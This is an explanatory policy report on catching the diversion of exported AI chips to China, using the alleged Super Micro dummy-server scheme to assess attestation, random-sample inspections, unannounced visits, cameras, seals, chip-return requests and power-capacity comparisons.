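In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men connected with the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom the prosecutors call a "fixer". The following allegations come mostly from the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

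Liaw and Chang allegedly had a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Many were assembled in the United States and went through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That is the value of the purchases, though people often repeat it as the amount smuggled. For diverted servers specifically, the prosecutors give a figure of at least $510 million, covering the few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025.

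Purchases on this scale attracted attention inside Super Micro. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of managing the auditors' access with Company-1's executives, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases. The leases were meant to show that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

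By the time of Super Micro's audit in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly gone to China. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At $400,000 per server, the price in the Malaysian order for 300 machines, the $2.5 billion Company-1 spent over the two years would buy around 6,000. The auditors may therefore have counted only about a third of what it bought, although prices vary and some purchases may have come after the audit.

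Some of the same dummies allegedly appeared again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came for a post-shipment verification. Surveillance cameras at the warehouse recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, then packing the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection. Sun also allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

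It isn't clear whether the staging fooled the inspectors. The prosecutors describe it as an attempt to pass the inspection, and they filed the indictment three months later. Super Micro's chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the schemes had deceived both the federal authorities and his own compliance team. He had an interest in saying so, since the company looks less careless if the government was also fooled.

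Paper reviews had not exposed the scheme either. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that a board member reviewed 11 of Super Micro's export transactions in 2024 and found no sign of diversion. Court records suggest that the alleged smuggling was already going on. A second internal investigation ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that the current senior managers had known about it. Super Micro is not a defendant.

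Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena, and EconoTimes more recently gave May 3, 2027 as his court date. Chang remains at large. Sun's plea makes the account more credible but does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang.

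On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case and alleged that the diversion was partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He is a fugitive. Five days before the new charges, Jensen Huang had told the Senate he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The charges allege otherwise, though Megaspeed is not a defendant. They also don't establish that Company-1 is Megaspeed, since the alleged scheme used several companies.

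### Credentials, working machines and attestation

The simplest lesson Avellar and Grunewald draw from the case is to check who is in the room. If the operator has to submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance, inspectors can compare them with identity documents at the door and turn away anyone who isn't on the list. Inspectors should also confirm the details independently, for example by calling the law firm at a number they looked up themselves, because a dishonest operator could submit a false name in advance too. These checks would have made it harder for Sun to play the part he is accused of playing. Inspectors would have learned nothing about the servers from them, but the checks still matter because inspectors rely on the people around them to explain delays, locked rooms and missing machines.

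Inspectors should also examine labels and stickers for signs of tampering. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if the forger was careless. Anyone who has seen the original serial number can print it on a new label, and it will match the inspector's list. In the alleged scheme, an auditor who compared every serial number would have found them all correct, so the stickers would have helped the dummies pass.

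Switching a machine on is a much stronger test. A non-working replica fails it immediately, however good its labels are. If all 2,107 servers in the August audit were dummies, testing any one of them would have exposed the deception. When only some are fake, the inspector needs to test a larger sample.

The dummies were in a warehouse, though, and a warehouse may not have the power and cooling to run real servers. A buyer can truthfully say that its servers are waiting for installation, as Megaspeed said of its closed boxes. The inspector could pick a few boxes at random and watch the operator install and start those servers in a data center. If that isn't possible, the inspector should at least ask why a company would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment in storage, since AI chips lose value quickly and earn nothing while they are stored.

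A machine that runs may still contain older or fewer accelerators than its label indicates, and the operator controls the software that displays the inventory. Attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity, addresses this. Each modern AI chip has a unique secret key, and the manufacturer can provide the information needed to check signatures made with it. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with its key. The inspector then checks the signature and looks up the chip's identity in the list of chips sold to this buyer.

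A replica can't produce a valid signature because it doesn't have the key. A recording of an earlier answer doesn't work either, because the random number is different each time. Attestation also works for individual accelerators, so a genuine server with three of its eight chips removed will return only five valid answers, even though it would pass a check of the label on its case.

The method works only if the chip has power, so it can't check chips in a sealed box. The manufacturer must keep accurate records of which chip went into which server and who bought it, and must share them with the inspector. The inspector must also make sure that the reply comes from the machine in the rack, and not over a network from a real chip somewhere else. Disconnecting the server from outside networks during the test prevents a remote reply, and timing the reply can help when no inspector is there to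 disconnect the server.

Attestation takes more time than reading a label, especially if the operator has to interrupt its customers' work. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers to screen the inventory and attestation to confirm the result. The inspector should choose machines for attestation at random from the whole inventory, because a well-made dummy would never be tested if only machines with suspicious labels were chosen.

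## What a single inspection can prove, in numbers

An inspector can check whether exported chips are in the data center today by counting all of them or, more cheaply, by checking a random sample. Neither method can show whether the chips will stay there after the inspector leaves. Simple probability formulas give a fair idea of which diversions a visit would catch.

The shares of missing chips, sample sizes and visit rates below are illustrative unless a source is named. Most examples use the hypothetical operator in Malaysia with 1,000 servers of eight accelerators each. A chip counts as missing if it is gone or a dummy has taken its place.

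### How many chips to check

Suppose a share m of the 8,000 chips is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − m, so the chance that n chips picked at random are all present is (1 − m)^n. The chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − m)^n

If 10% of the chips are missing, an inspector who makes 30 checks will find at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. If 1% are missing, the inspector will find one only about 26% of the time with 30 checks, and needs about 300 checks to reach 95%.

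| Share missing | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 3 divided by the share of chips missing. If 1% are missing, that is 300 checks. The size of the site hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for 80,000 chips as for 8,000, but 1% of the larger site is 800 chips instead of 80.

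The formula slightly understates the chance of detection because it allows the inspector to pick the same chip twice. The exact version uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without putting them back. If M of N chips are missing, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is C(N − M, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The difference is tiny for 8,000 chips. For a site with 100 chips and 10 missing, the exact chance of detection with 30 checks is 97.7%, compared with 95.8% from the simple formula.

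Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of calculation for decades. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the sample size as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion and D is the smallest number of missing items that would matter. For N = 8,000 chips, D = 80 and β = 5%, the formula gives 295 checks. The agency's common verification levels are less demanding. Low, medium and high mean detection chances of 20%, 50% and 90%, which would take 23, 70 and 227 checks here.

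Someone has to choose D. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, since a data center needs many chips to train a frontier model. This is right if the chips all come from one site. Nine random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that has sent away 300 of its 1,000 servers. But a smuggler could also get 8,000 chips by taking 80, or 1%, from each of 100 such sites. If one company runs all the sites, the inspector can pool the samples, and 30 checks at each of ten sites are as good as 300 at one. If the sites are unrelated, a gap at one is little evidence about the rest.

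Chips also tend to leave in whole servers. If the missing 1% consists of ten complete servers, checking all eight chips in a server is no better than checking one, because either all are there or all are gone. The inspector would then have to check 259 of the 1,000 servers for a 95% chance of finding one missing. At five minutes per server, that takes one person nearly three working days. If an operator instead took one chip from every server, checking all eight chips in any single server would reveal it. An inspector should therefore pick servers at random and check every chip in each.

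### Why a clean sample can mislead

All these percentages depend on a complete list. If the operator leaves the missing servers off the list, m is zero and the chance of detection is zero at any sample size.

These calculations also assume that the inspector recognizes a missing chip when it comes up in the sample. The IAEA's detection probability combines the chance of selecting a defective item with the chance of identifying it as defective. If a fraction m of the chips are dummies and the inspector recognizes each one with probability q, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − qm)^n. Suppose 10% of the chips are dummies with good labels, and an inspector who reads only the labels notices one in ten. Thirty checks then succeed 26% of the time, instead of 96% if the inspector recognized every dummy. Switching the machines on or using attestation would bring q close to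 1, which may help far more than checking more chips.

A warehouse operator can also explain any missing chip by saying it shipped the day before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that the operator can't use this excuse for every chip the inspector asks to see.

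Honest operators will have mismatches too. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a sample of 300 chips checked against a year-old list would include at least one replaced chip about 74% of the time. A single wrong serial number is a reason to ask for the repair record, and perhaps to draw a second sample. The IAEA generally sets its statistical tests to raise a false alarm only about 1% of the time, and an inspector who reported every mismatch as diversion would far exceed that rate.

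If 1% or more of the chips were missing, the chance of finding all 300 sampled chips in order would be about 5% or less. The chance that fewer than 1% are missing also depends on how much reason there was to suspect the operator before the inspection, so it is not necessarily 95%. An inspection like this would often fail to detect 30 missing chips.

### A perfect count and the day after

Suppose the inspector checks all 8,000 chips, makes no mistakes and finds every one. If a truck takes them away the next morning, the inspection could not have detected it. The reported removal of 2,400 H100s from Malaysia is an example.

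Only a later visit can help, and the sampling formula works for days much as it does for chips. Assume that unannounced visits come at random, on average k times a year, and that each is independent of the ones before. The chance of a visit on any given day is k/365. If the chips are away for T years, the chance that no visit falls in that time is (1 − k/365)^(365T), which is very close to e^(−kT). The chance that at least one visit falls within the absence is therefore:

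1 − e^(−kT)

With two visits a year, a three-month absence has a 39% chance of coinciding with one. The table assumes that a visitor always notices.

| Visits a year, on average | Away 1 month | Away 3 months | Away 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 15% | 39% | 86% |
| 4 | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| 12 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Chips sold to a smuggler usually don't come back, so an inspector will eventually find them missing if the visits continue and nobody replaces the chips with dummies. The problem is the delay, during which the buyer can use the chips. If visits are random and average two a year, the next one is six months away on average, however long it has been since the last. It takes a year and a half for the chance of a visit to reach 95%.

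The two formulas can be combined. If an inspector who checks only a sample has probability p of finding the gap on each visit, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−kpT). If an operator is missing 1% of its chips for a year, two visits with 300 checks each would have an 85% chance of detecting it. Twelve visits with 30 checks each would have a 96% chance, with 360 checks in total instead of 600. Frequent, small visits make better use of the checks, but each visit also has travel costs, which may well determine which schedule is better.

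Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random AI chip within six months would take about 70 inspections a month per million chips, with more visits to sites that have more chips. The random-visit formula gives a similar answer under simple assumptions. It requires about six visits a year to each site for the same chance of detection, so 70 inspections a month, or 840 a year, would cover 140 sites with around 7,000 chips each.

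The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Grunewald considers this an upper bound, since competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. But it comes to only about $3,000 per visit, which might pay for a local auditor to spend a day at the site but seems unlikely to cover three days of opening servers.

BIS could not do this with its present staff. The 840 visits would equal more than half of the end-use checks it makes in a year, and it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. A company that had imported 136,000 chips, as Megaspeed did, would need nine or ten visits a month.

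### Announce the odds, not the dates

An operator that knows the date of a visit can first bring back chips it has lent to a forbidden user, or set up replicas of chips it has sold, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. If chips leave and return between scheduled visits, the chance of detecting their absence is zero, however many visits there are.

Mathematicians study this kind of problem as an inspection game, a model with two players, an inspector and a party that may have an interest in breaking a rule and would do so strategically (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control*). The inspector aims to deter violations and to detect any that occur as surely and as early as possible (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*).

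Inspection dates should be random. Suppose the inspector can make one visit a year, and the operator wants to lend out its chips for one quarter and then return them. If the inspector always comes in December, the operator can lend them in spring without being caught. If the inspector picks the quarter at random, with equal chances, the operator has a 25% chance of being caught whichever quarter it chooses. No other schedule can guarantee more, because the chances for the four quarters add up to 100%, so at least one must be 25% or less. Whether 25% is enough to deter the operator depends on the penalty.

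The operator can avoid being caught under this lottery by waiting for the visit before it cheats. Once the inspector has come, the rest of the year is safe, and if nobody has come by the end of September, the operator knows to comply until January. It gets its free quarter in three years out of four, without any risk. The solution is to hold a new lottery every quarter, with a 25% chance of a visit each time, regardless of earlier visits. The inspector will come twice or more in some years, and not at all in about a third of years, but the operator never learns that it is safe. The formula for random visits also depends on earlier visits not changing the chance of the next one.

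The inspector also has to keep to the plan. An inspector who believes an operator is honest would rather skip the trip. But an operator that guesses this has a reason to cheat, which gives the inspector a reason to go after all. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that the inspector can break this circle by announcing a strategy and committing to it. For chips, BIS could publish the odds of a visit and keep the dates secret. It would then have to make the trips even in a year when money is short and every earlier visit has found nothing.

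One advantage of fixed schedules is that a visit every six months is certain to reveal a permanent removal within six months, if the operator can neither bring the chips back nor fake them. Random visits at the same average rate leave a 14% chance that nobody comes for a whole year. Nuclear inspectors use both fixed and random visits. For chips, most visits should probably be random, since fakes have allegedly been used against inspectors at least twice.

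*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes an experiment that randomly assigned fish markets to receive inspectors who fined vendors for illegal sales of hake. It reports that visits reduced illegal sales much more when the schedule was unpredictable, even after accounting for cheating. Where visits were predictable, the share of frozen hake on sale rose over time as vendors adapted. A smuggler with a $120 million order has much more at stake than a fish vendor, so an operator would presumably try harder to learn the schedule.

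Choosing inspection dates at random helps little if the inspector then gives a week's notice. For routine nuclear inspections, the IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week elsewhere, though it may make some visits without notice. States that have accepted the stricter rules of an Additional Protocol allow access within two hours, according to Baker. For chips, the right notice period depends on how fast an operator could bring in missing chips or replicas before the inspector arrives. Bringing thousands of accelerators back from China would take days, but moving replicas from a nearby warehouse could take an afternoon.

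BIS would find it hard to arrive unannounced because its visits require consent, but it could ask for standing consent when it grants a license. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the US chip security bill would not ensure surprise either, because it refers only to "periodic" audits.

### The same chips at two sites

Suppose an operator has told BIS that it keeps 4,000 chips at each of two data centers, but it has sold half of them. An inspector counts 4,000 at the first site on Monday. The operator then trucks those chips to the second site, where the inspector counts them again on Thursday. Both counts are accurate, but together they seem to confirm 8,000 chips when the operator has only 4,000.

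Nuclear inspectors use the term "borrowing" for moving material between facilities so that it is counted at both. To prevent it, the IAEA uses simultaneous inspections, visiting two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. For chips, two teams would have to arrive on the same day, or the second visit would have to begin before a truck could bring chips from the first site. Warehouses would have to be inspected too. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's hardware came from several sites and separate warehouses. Nobody has alleged that Megaspeed moved chips between visits, but such counts can be safely added together only if the inspection dates rule that out.

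Swaps are easier to detect with chips than with many nuclear materials, because each chip has its own identity. If the inspector asks for particular serial numbers from the second site's list, the borrowed chips will have the wrong ones. Attestation would expose the swap even if the operator changed the labels.

An inspector without separate lists for the two sites could record the identities of the chips in each sample and look for duplicates. If the same 4,000 chips are shown at both sites and the inspector attests 30 at each, the chance that the two samples share a chip is only about 20%. With 300 at each, a duplicate is practically certain.

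At nuclear fuel plants, the IAEA sometimes replaces simultaneous visits with random ones at short notice. The operator regularly submits data on its operations, in what the agency calls mailbox declarations, before it knows whether inspectors will come to check them. A chip operator could do the same with a daily list of which servers are at which site. To borrow chips from another site, it would then have to either list them at both sites, which software could detect without a visit, or leave one site short and risk an inspection there.

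### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

Even if visits are at random times, a chip that an inspector sees on January 10 and again on July 3 could have spent the spring in another country. Continuity of knowledge means having unbroken evidence that an item has not been moved or swapped between visits. The IAEA maintains it with seals, cameras and other devices. If the evidence is intact, inspectors have less to measure again. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone removed material, so inspectors have to verify the contents.

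The devices don't have to work forever, only until someone can respond. Under the standard agreement between the agency and a state, the objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, as Larrimore (2012) quotes it in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*. Both "timely" and "significant" have numbers attached. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The time limit comes from how long it would take to turn the material into bomb components:

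| Material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

The agency can use such estimates to plan how often to inspect each material, so that it has a chance to find a diversion before someone builds a bomb.

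Chips have no equivalent deadline. A diverted accelerator needs only transport, power and a network, with no conversion step, so it can be running within days or weeks. The forbidden computing then accumulates until the chip breaks or becomes obsolete. Even with monthly visits, diverted chips would often be in use before inspectors could detect the diversion. But late detection is more useful than it would be with a bomb, because finding the chips after six months may still prevent years of use.

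There is no natural significant quantity for chips either. Diverting eight chips is a nuisance and diverting 50,000 is serious, but there is no clear threshold in between. The nuclear thresholds are disputed too. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* mentions an earlier proposal to cut those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. For chips, an agency would have to choose a number mostly on policy grounds, then calculate sample sizes from it.

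Nuclear work also leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterward by wiping a surface with a cloth, so a later visit can reveal an earlier violation. A server that has been to China and back has no similar traces on it. Its logs might show a gap, but the operator may be able to edit them. For a temporary absence, the T in the formula therefore ends when the chip returns, unless an independent record shows that it was away.

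Nuclear inspections have a good record at declared facilities. Baker finds no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, which may be because inspections deter diversion or because cheating elsewhere was easier. The known failures were at undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and the IAEA learned of secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence services. Likewise, visits to listed data centers can show that chips are missing, but not where they went.

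## Checks that repeat or extend the visit: video, seals, return requests and power use

An inspection covers one day, and travel and labor limit how often an inspector can come back. Cameras, seals and requests to send in a particular chip can cover some of the time between visits. Trade records, leases and satellite images can help show whether a company has anywhere to run the chips it bought. These methods don't need a signal from the chip, so several also work for chips still in boxes.

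### Fixed cameras

An operator can install cameras in its server rooms and give BIS or an accredited auditor access to the footage. Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras in this way. The IAEA's Next-Generation Surveillance System keeps cameras in housings that reveal tampering, so inspectors can check on nuclear material without being there. The UN Special Commission, which oversaw Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War, installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands to confirm that nobody was testing prohibited engines.

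The auditor needs to know that the footage is genuine and current. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras with an identity certificate, a cryptographic credential stored in the hardware. The camera signs its footage, including the time and place. The auditor checks the signature to confirm that the footage came from that camera and that nobody altered it afterward, and checks the time to confirm that the footage is current. Each camera should also be in view of at least one other, which would record anyone who covers or moves it.

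A signature can't show that the scene in front of the lens is real. It would still be valid if an operator placed a screen in front of the camera or moved the camera to a room full of dummies. The tamper-evident housing and overlapping views are meant to prevent this. Nuclear inspectors also have laser curtains, which combine cameras with laser scanners that detect movement across a virtual boundary around the guarded items. An operator would have to deceive both at the same time.

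Suitable cameras may be hard to find. The IAEA's own models are not on sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial camera they found adds the time and location to its footage. Satellite positioning often fails inside large buildings anyway, so an inspector might have to record each camera's location when it is installed.

Cameras show racks and people, but not which chips are inside the servers. Footage of a technician pulling out a server looks much the same whether the purpose is repair or theft, so the auditor has to compare removals with the repair log. An operator with 8,000 accelerators would replace about 36 chips a year, which is few enough to check individually. Technicians also open servers to replace other parts, so the total number of events to check would be higher.

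Cameras are most useful after an on-site inspection has confirmed that the chips are real. The footage can then help show whether anyone has moved or replaced them before the next visit. Customers who rent the servers may dislike permanent cameras. The main costs are installation and staff time to review the footage, though Avellar and Grunewald give no prices. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning a sophisticated operator could find a way around it.

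### Walkthroughs directed by an auditor

If fixed cameras aren't practical, a data center employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives instructions over a live connection. The auditor has the inventory and floor plan, and asks to see the outside of the building, the server rooms, particular racks and a random sample of serial numbers. The employee may also have to open a server. Afterward, the auditor compares the video with the export and inventory records.

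At five minutes per server, a sample of 30 would take two and a half hours and nobody would have to travel, so an auditor could hold these sessions much more often than visits. If sessions took place at random times, averaging one a month, there would be a 95% chance that at least one fell while chips were missing for three months, although the auditor would still have to notice that they were gone.

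The new weakness is synthetic video. An operator could replace the live feed with video, generated by AI in real time, of a full server room that no longer exists. A company that runs an AI data center probably has the computing power to do this. Avellar and Grunewald recommend unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code that the auditor has just read out. This exposes a recording, but a good enough video generator could add the code to the fake scene.

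The auditor can make video harder to fake by asking to see details that an earlier inspector photographed, such as a dent in a rack or the way certain cables run, and checking that they match. But an operator that filmed the whole room before selling the servers might be able to reproduce those details. Signed video from a camera that the auditor supplied would help, as long as nobody could point the camera at a screen.

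An operator can also deceive the auditor without AI. The employee might walk through a similar room in another building, though an unbroken shot from the street to the rack would make this harder. Replicas are a bigger problem, since labeled dummies like those alleged in the Super Micro case might look convincing on video. A suspicious auditor can ask the employee to switch a machine on, but cannot disconnect it from the network or look behind it in person. A good walkthrough therefore shouldn't replace a visit that other evidence already justifies.

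### Seals on servers and boxes

A tamper-evident seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector closed it. The IAEA has used metal seals with unique markings on the inside. Inspectors record the markings beforehand and compare them after removing the seal. The IAEA also uses fiber-optic seals, some of which record electronically when someone opens them. Seals could also save inspectors some work when checking chips, though Avellar and Grunewald do not include them among their proposed methods.

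An inspector could open a server, verify its eight accelerators by attestation and seal the lid. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector can read the seal's number instead of repeating the whole test. The seal would also make it harder to remove a few chips while leaving the server in place.

But someone could move a sealed server to Shanghai and back without opening its lid. Detecting this would require a seal that attaches the server to the rack, and separate evidence that the rack stayed in the building. Cameras could provide that evidence, which is one reason to use them with seals.

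Repairs will break some seals. At the annual replacement rate of 0.45%, accelerator replacements alone would break the seal on a 72-chip rack about once every three years, and the seal on an eight-accelerator server about once every 28 years. Sealing individual servers would therefore make each seal last longer, but it would take many more seals. After a repair, the operator would have to wait for an inspector or apply a new seal on camera.

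Seals are better suited to boxes in a warehouse, because nobody should need to repair what is inside. An inspector could open a random sample of the boxes and seal all of them. The operator then couldn't fill an empty box before the next visit without leaving evidence, though a seal wouldn't prove that an unopened box contained chips. The seals would have to be harder to transfer than the serial-number stickers that brokers allegedly moved with a hair dryer in the Super Micro case.

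### Return requests

BIS could check chips without returning to the data center by picking a serial number at random and ordering the owner to ship that chip to a US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office within, say, 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chip's identifiers against the records and send it back. If the chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

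The short deadline makes it difficult to retrieve a chip from another country. A smuggler who had sold 2,000 accelerators would have to find the right one, persuade its new user to remove it and bring it back across the border. This may still be possible, since a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes less than six hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, whose records would show where it collected the parcel. The smuggler would need to get the chip into Malaysia before handing it over, and a 24-hour deadline would leave little time for that.

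Because BIS names the chip, an operator can't send one borrowed from another site. It also can't excuse a failure to return the chip by saying it is waiting to be installed, because a boxed chip is even easier to ship than one in use. But a successful return shows only that the owner could get hold of the chip in time. The chip might have been in the wrong building, or with a forbidden user in the same country. BIS should keep returned chips eligible for later draws, since their owner could otherwise sell them without risking another request.

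Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would be a small burden because data centers already replace chips, and they expect random returns to add only a small fraction to that work. They cite the study that found the 0.45% annual replacement rate among 1,056 GPUs.

Whether that is right depends on how small a diversion BIS wants to catch, because a few return requests would probably reveal a large diversion but could easily miss a small one. At a site with 8,000 accelerators and about 36 replacements a year, eight requests would be a modest addition. They would have a 94% chance of including a missing chip if 30% of the chips were gone, but only a 57% chance if 10% were gone. If 1% were missing, BIS would need about 300 requests to reach 95%, more than eight times the normal number of replacements a year.

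The replacement rate also leaves out the work a server loses while technicians deal with one of its chips. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, an earlier version of the same study, report that staff took the whole server offline even to reset a single GPU. They estimate an average service time of 0.3 hours, but waiting for running jobs to finish, doing maintenance and restarting the server could take up to 48 hours. So an honest operator could miss the deadline unless it stopped customers' jobs early.

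Newer hardware makes returns harder. According to Lenovo's product guide for its GB300 rack, four accelerators share a liquid-cooled tray that weighs 29 kilograms. The company recommends keeping complete spare trays equal to 2% of the order. If the owner has to ship the whole tray, a request for one chip would take four out of service. A spare would reduce the lost time, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could lend replacements from its own reserve.

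The embassy or consulate would need secure storage and trained staff. The staff might receive a replica, or a different chip with the right serial number attached. Attestation would detect either, but only if the chip is running. Lenovo's tray needs liquid cooling and a 50-volt connection in the rack, so staff could not plug it into a wall socket and would need special test equipment or access to a laboratory. BIS could limit the cost by starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

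### A registry of chips

BIS needs to know which chips exist and who has them before it can request their return. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which BIS could use instead of the operator's own inventory.

Inspectors and auditors could use the same registry as their independent list. It could also reveal contradictions between companies' reports, such as two companies claiming the same chip or a seller reporting more deliveries than the buyer did. In the Megaspeed case, a registry could have shown which of the imported chips Nvidia's staff had not yet seen.

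Creating the first entries should be fairly easy because a few manufacturers know the serial numbers. Keeping them current is harder because every repair and change of owner would require an update. Without those updates, BIS would send requests to companies that no longer had the chips. The registry would ideally cover re-exports, but foreign resellers and governments would have to cooperate, and they may not do so in some of the places where diversion is most likely.

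A smuggler could also claim that a missing chip had broken and been scrapped. BIS could require owners to hand in broken chips, or it could at least compare reported failures with the normal rate. An operator with 8,000 accelerators would normally report about 36 failures a year, so it would need to explain a report of 400.

### Imports and places to put them

An outsider can sometimes find a problem without the operator's help by comparing how many chips a company imported with how many its buildings can run. Customs records give a date, a value and usually the importer, and journalists used them to count Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs. Searching these records costs less than a visit, but they rarely identify individual chips and show only that goods entered a country. If a chip goes from Malaysia to Indonesia, it may appear in both countries' import records, and if a smuggler later takes it to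 China under a false description, the export records may not show it.

Capacity figures can come from leases, company announcements or landlords' letters to banks. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed a gap between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data center capacity. Thairath Online notes that Bloomberg found the same kind of gap but no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

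Prosecutors made a similar comparison in the Super Micro case. The indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, alleges that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use all the servers it was buying. A landlord or its lender is a better source than the tenant, who can produce false leases, as the defendants allegedly helped to do. But a landlord could also be wrong or dishonest.

### How many racks fit in 18 megawatts?

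Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts of capacity from the data center company DayOne, according to unnamed people cited in Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Coglianese, 2026, *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*). If the figure is right, it gives a rough limit on how many of Nvidia's GB300 racks could run there.

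Lenovo says its 72-chip rack uses 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. At 135 kilowatts each, 18 megawatts is enough for 133 complete racks. It isn't clear whether the 18 megawatts are only for computing equipment or also cover cooling, so the last row of the table assumes that a quarter of the power goes to cooling and other equipment.

| Assumption | Power for racks | Power per rack | Racks | GB300 chips |
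|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal full load | 18 MW | 135 kW | 133 | 9,576 |
| Every rack at its peak | 18 MW | 155 kW | 116 | 8,352 |
| A quarter used for other equipment | 13.5 MW | 135 kW | 100 | 7,200 |

Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. They would need about 33 megawatts, so the Speedmatrix site could run only a little over half of them, even under the most generous assumption.

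Megaspeed had several other sites, so this is not necessarily suspicious. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge Data Centres had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed in Malaysia, at what was by far its largest site. That would be enough power for 506 GB300 racks, more than twice the November imports, if nothing else were running there.

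Comparing the leased power with Megaspeed's total imports shows how easily this method can mislead. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10 kilowatts, so at that rate 136,000 accelerators would need about 170 megawatts. The two leases add up to only 86.4 megawatts, and they may not have overlapped in time. But even the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia's staff cataloged would need about 108 megawatts. Either Megaspeed had more capacity elsewhere, or many of the machines were switched off or used less power than an H100 server. An analyst who knew only about these two leases could have concluded that chips were missing when Nvidia's staff had recently seen them.

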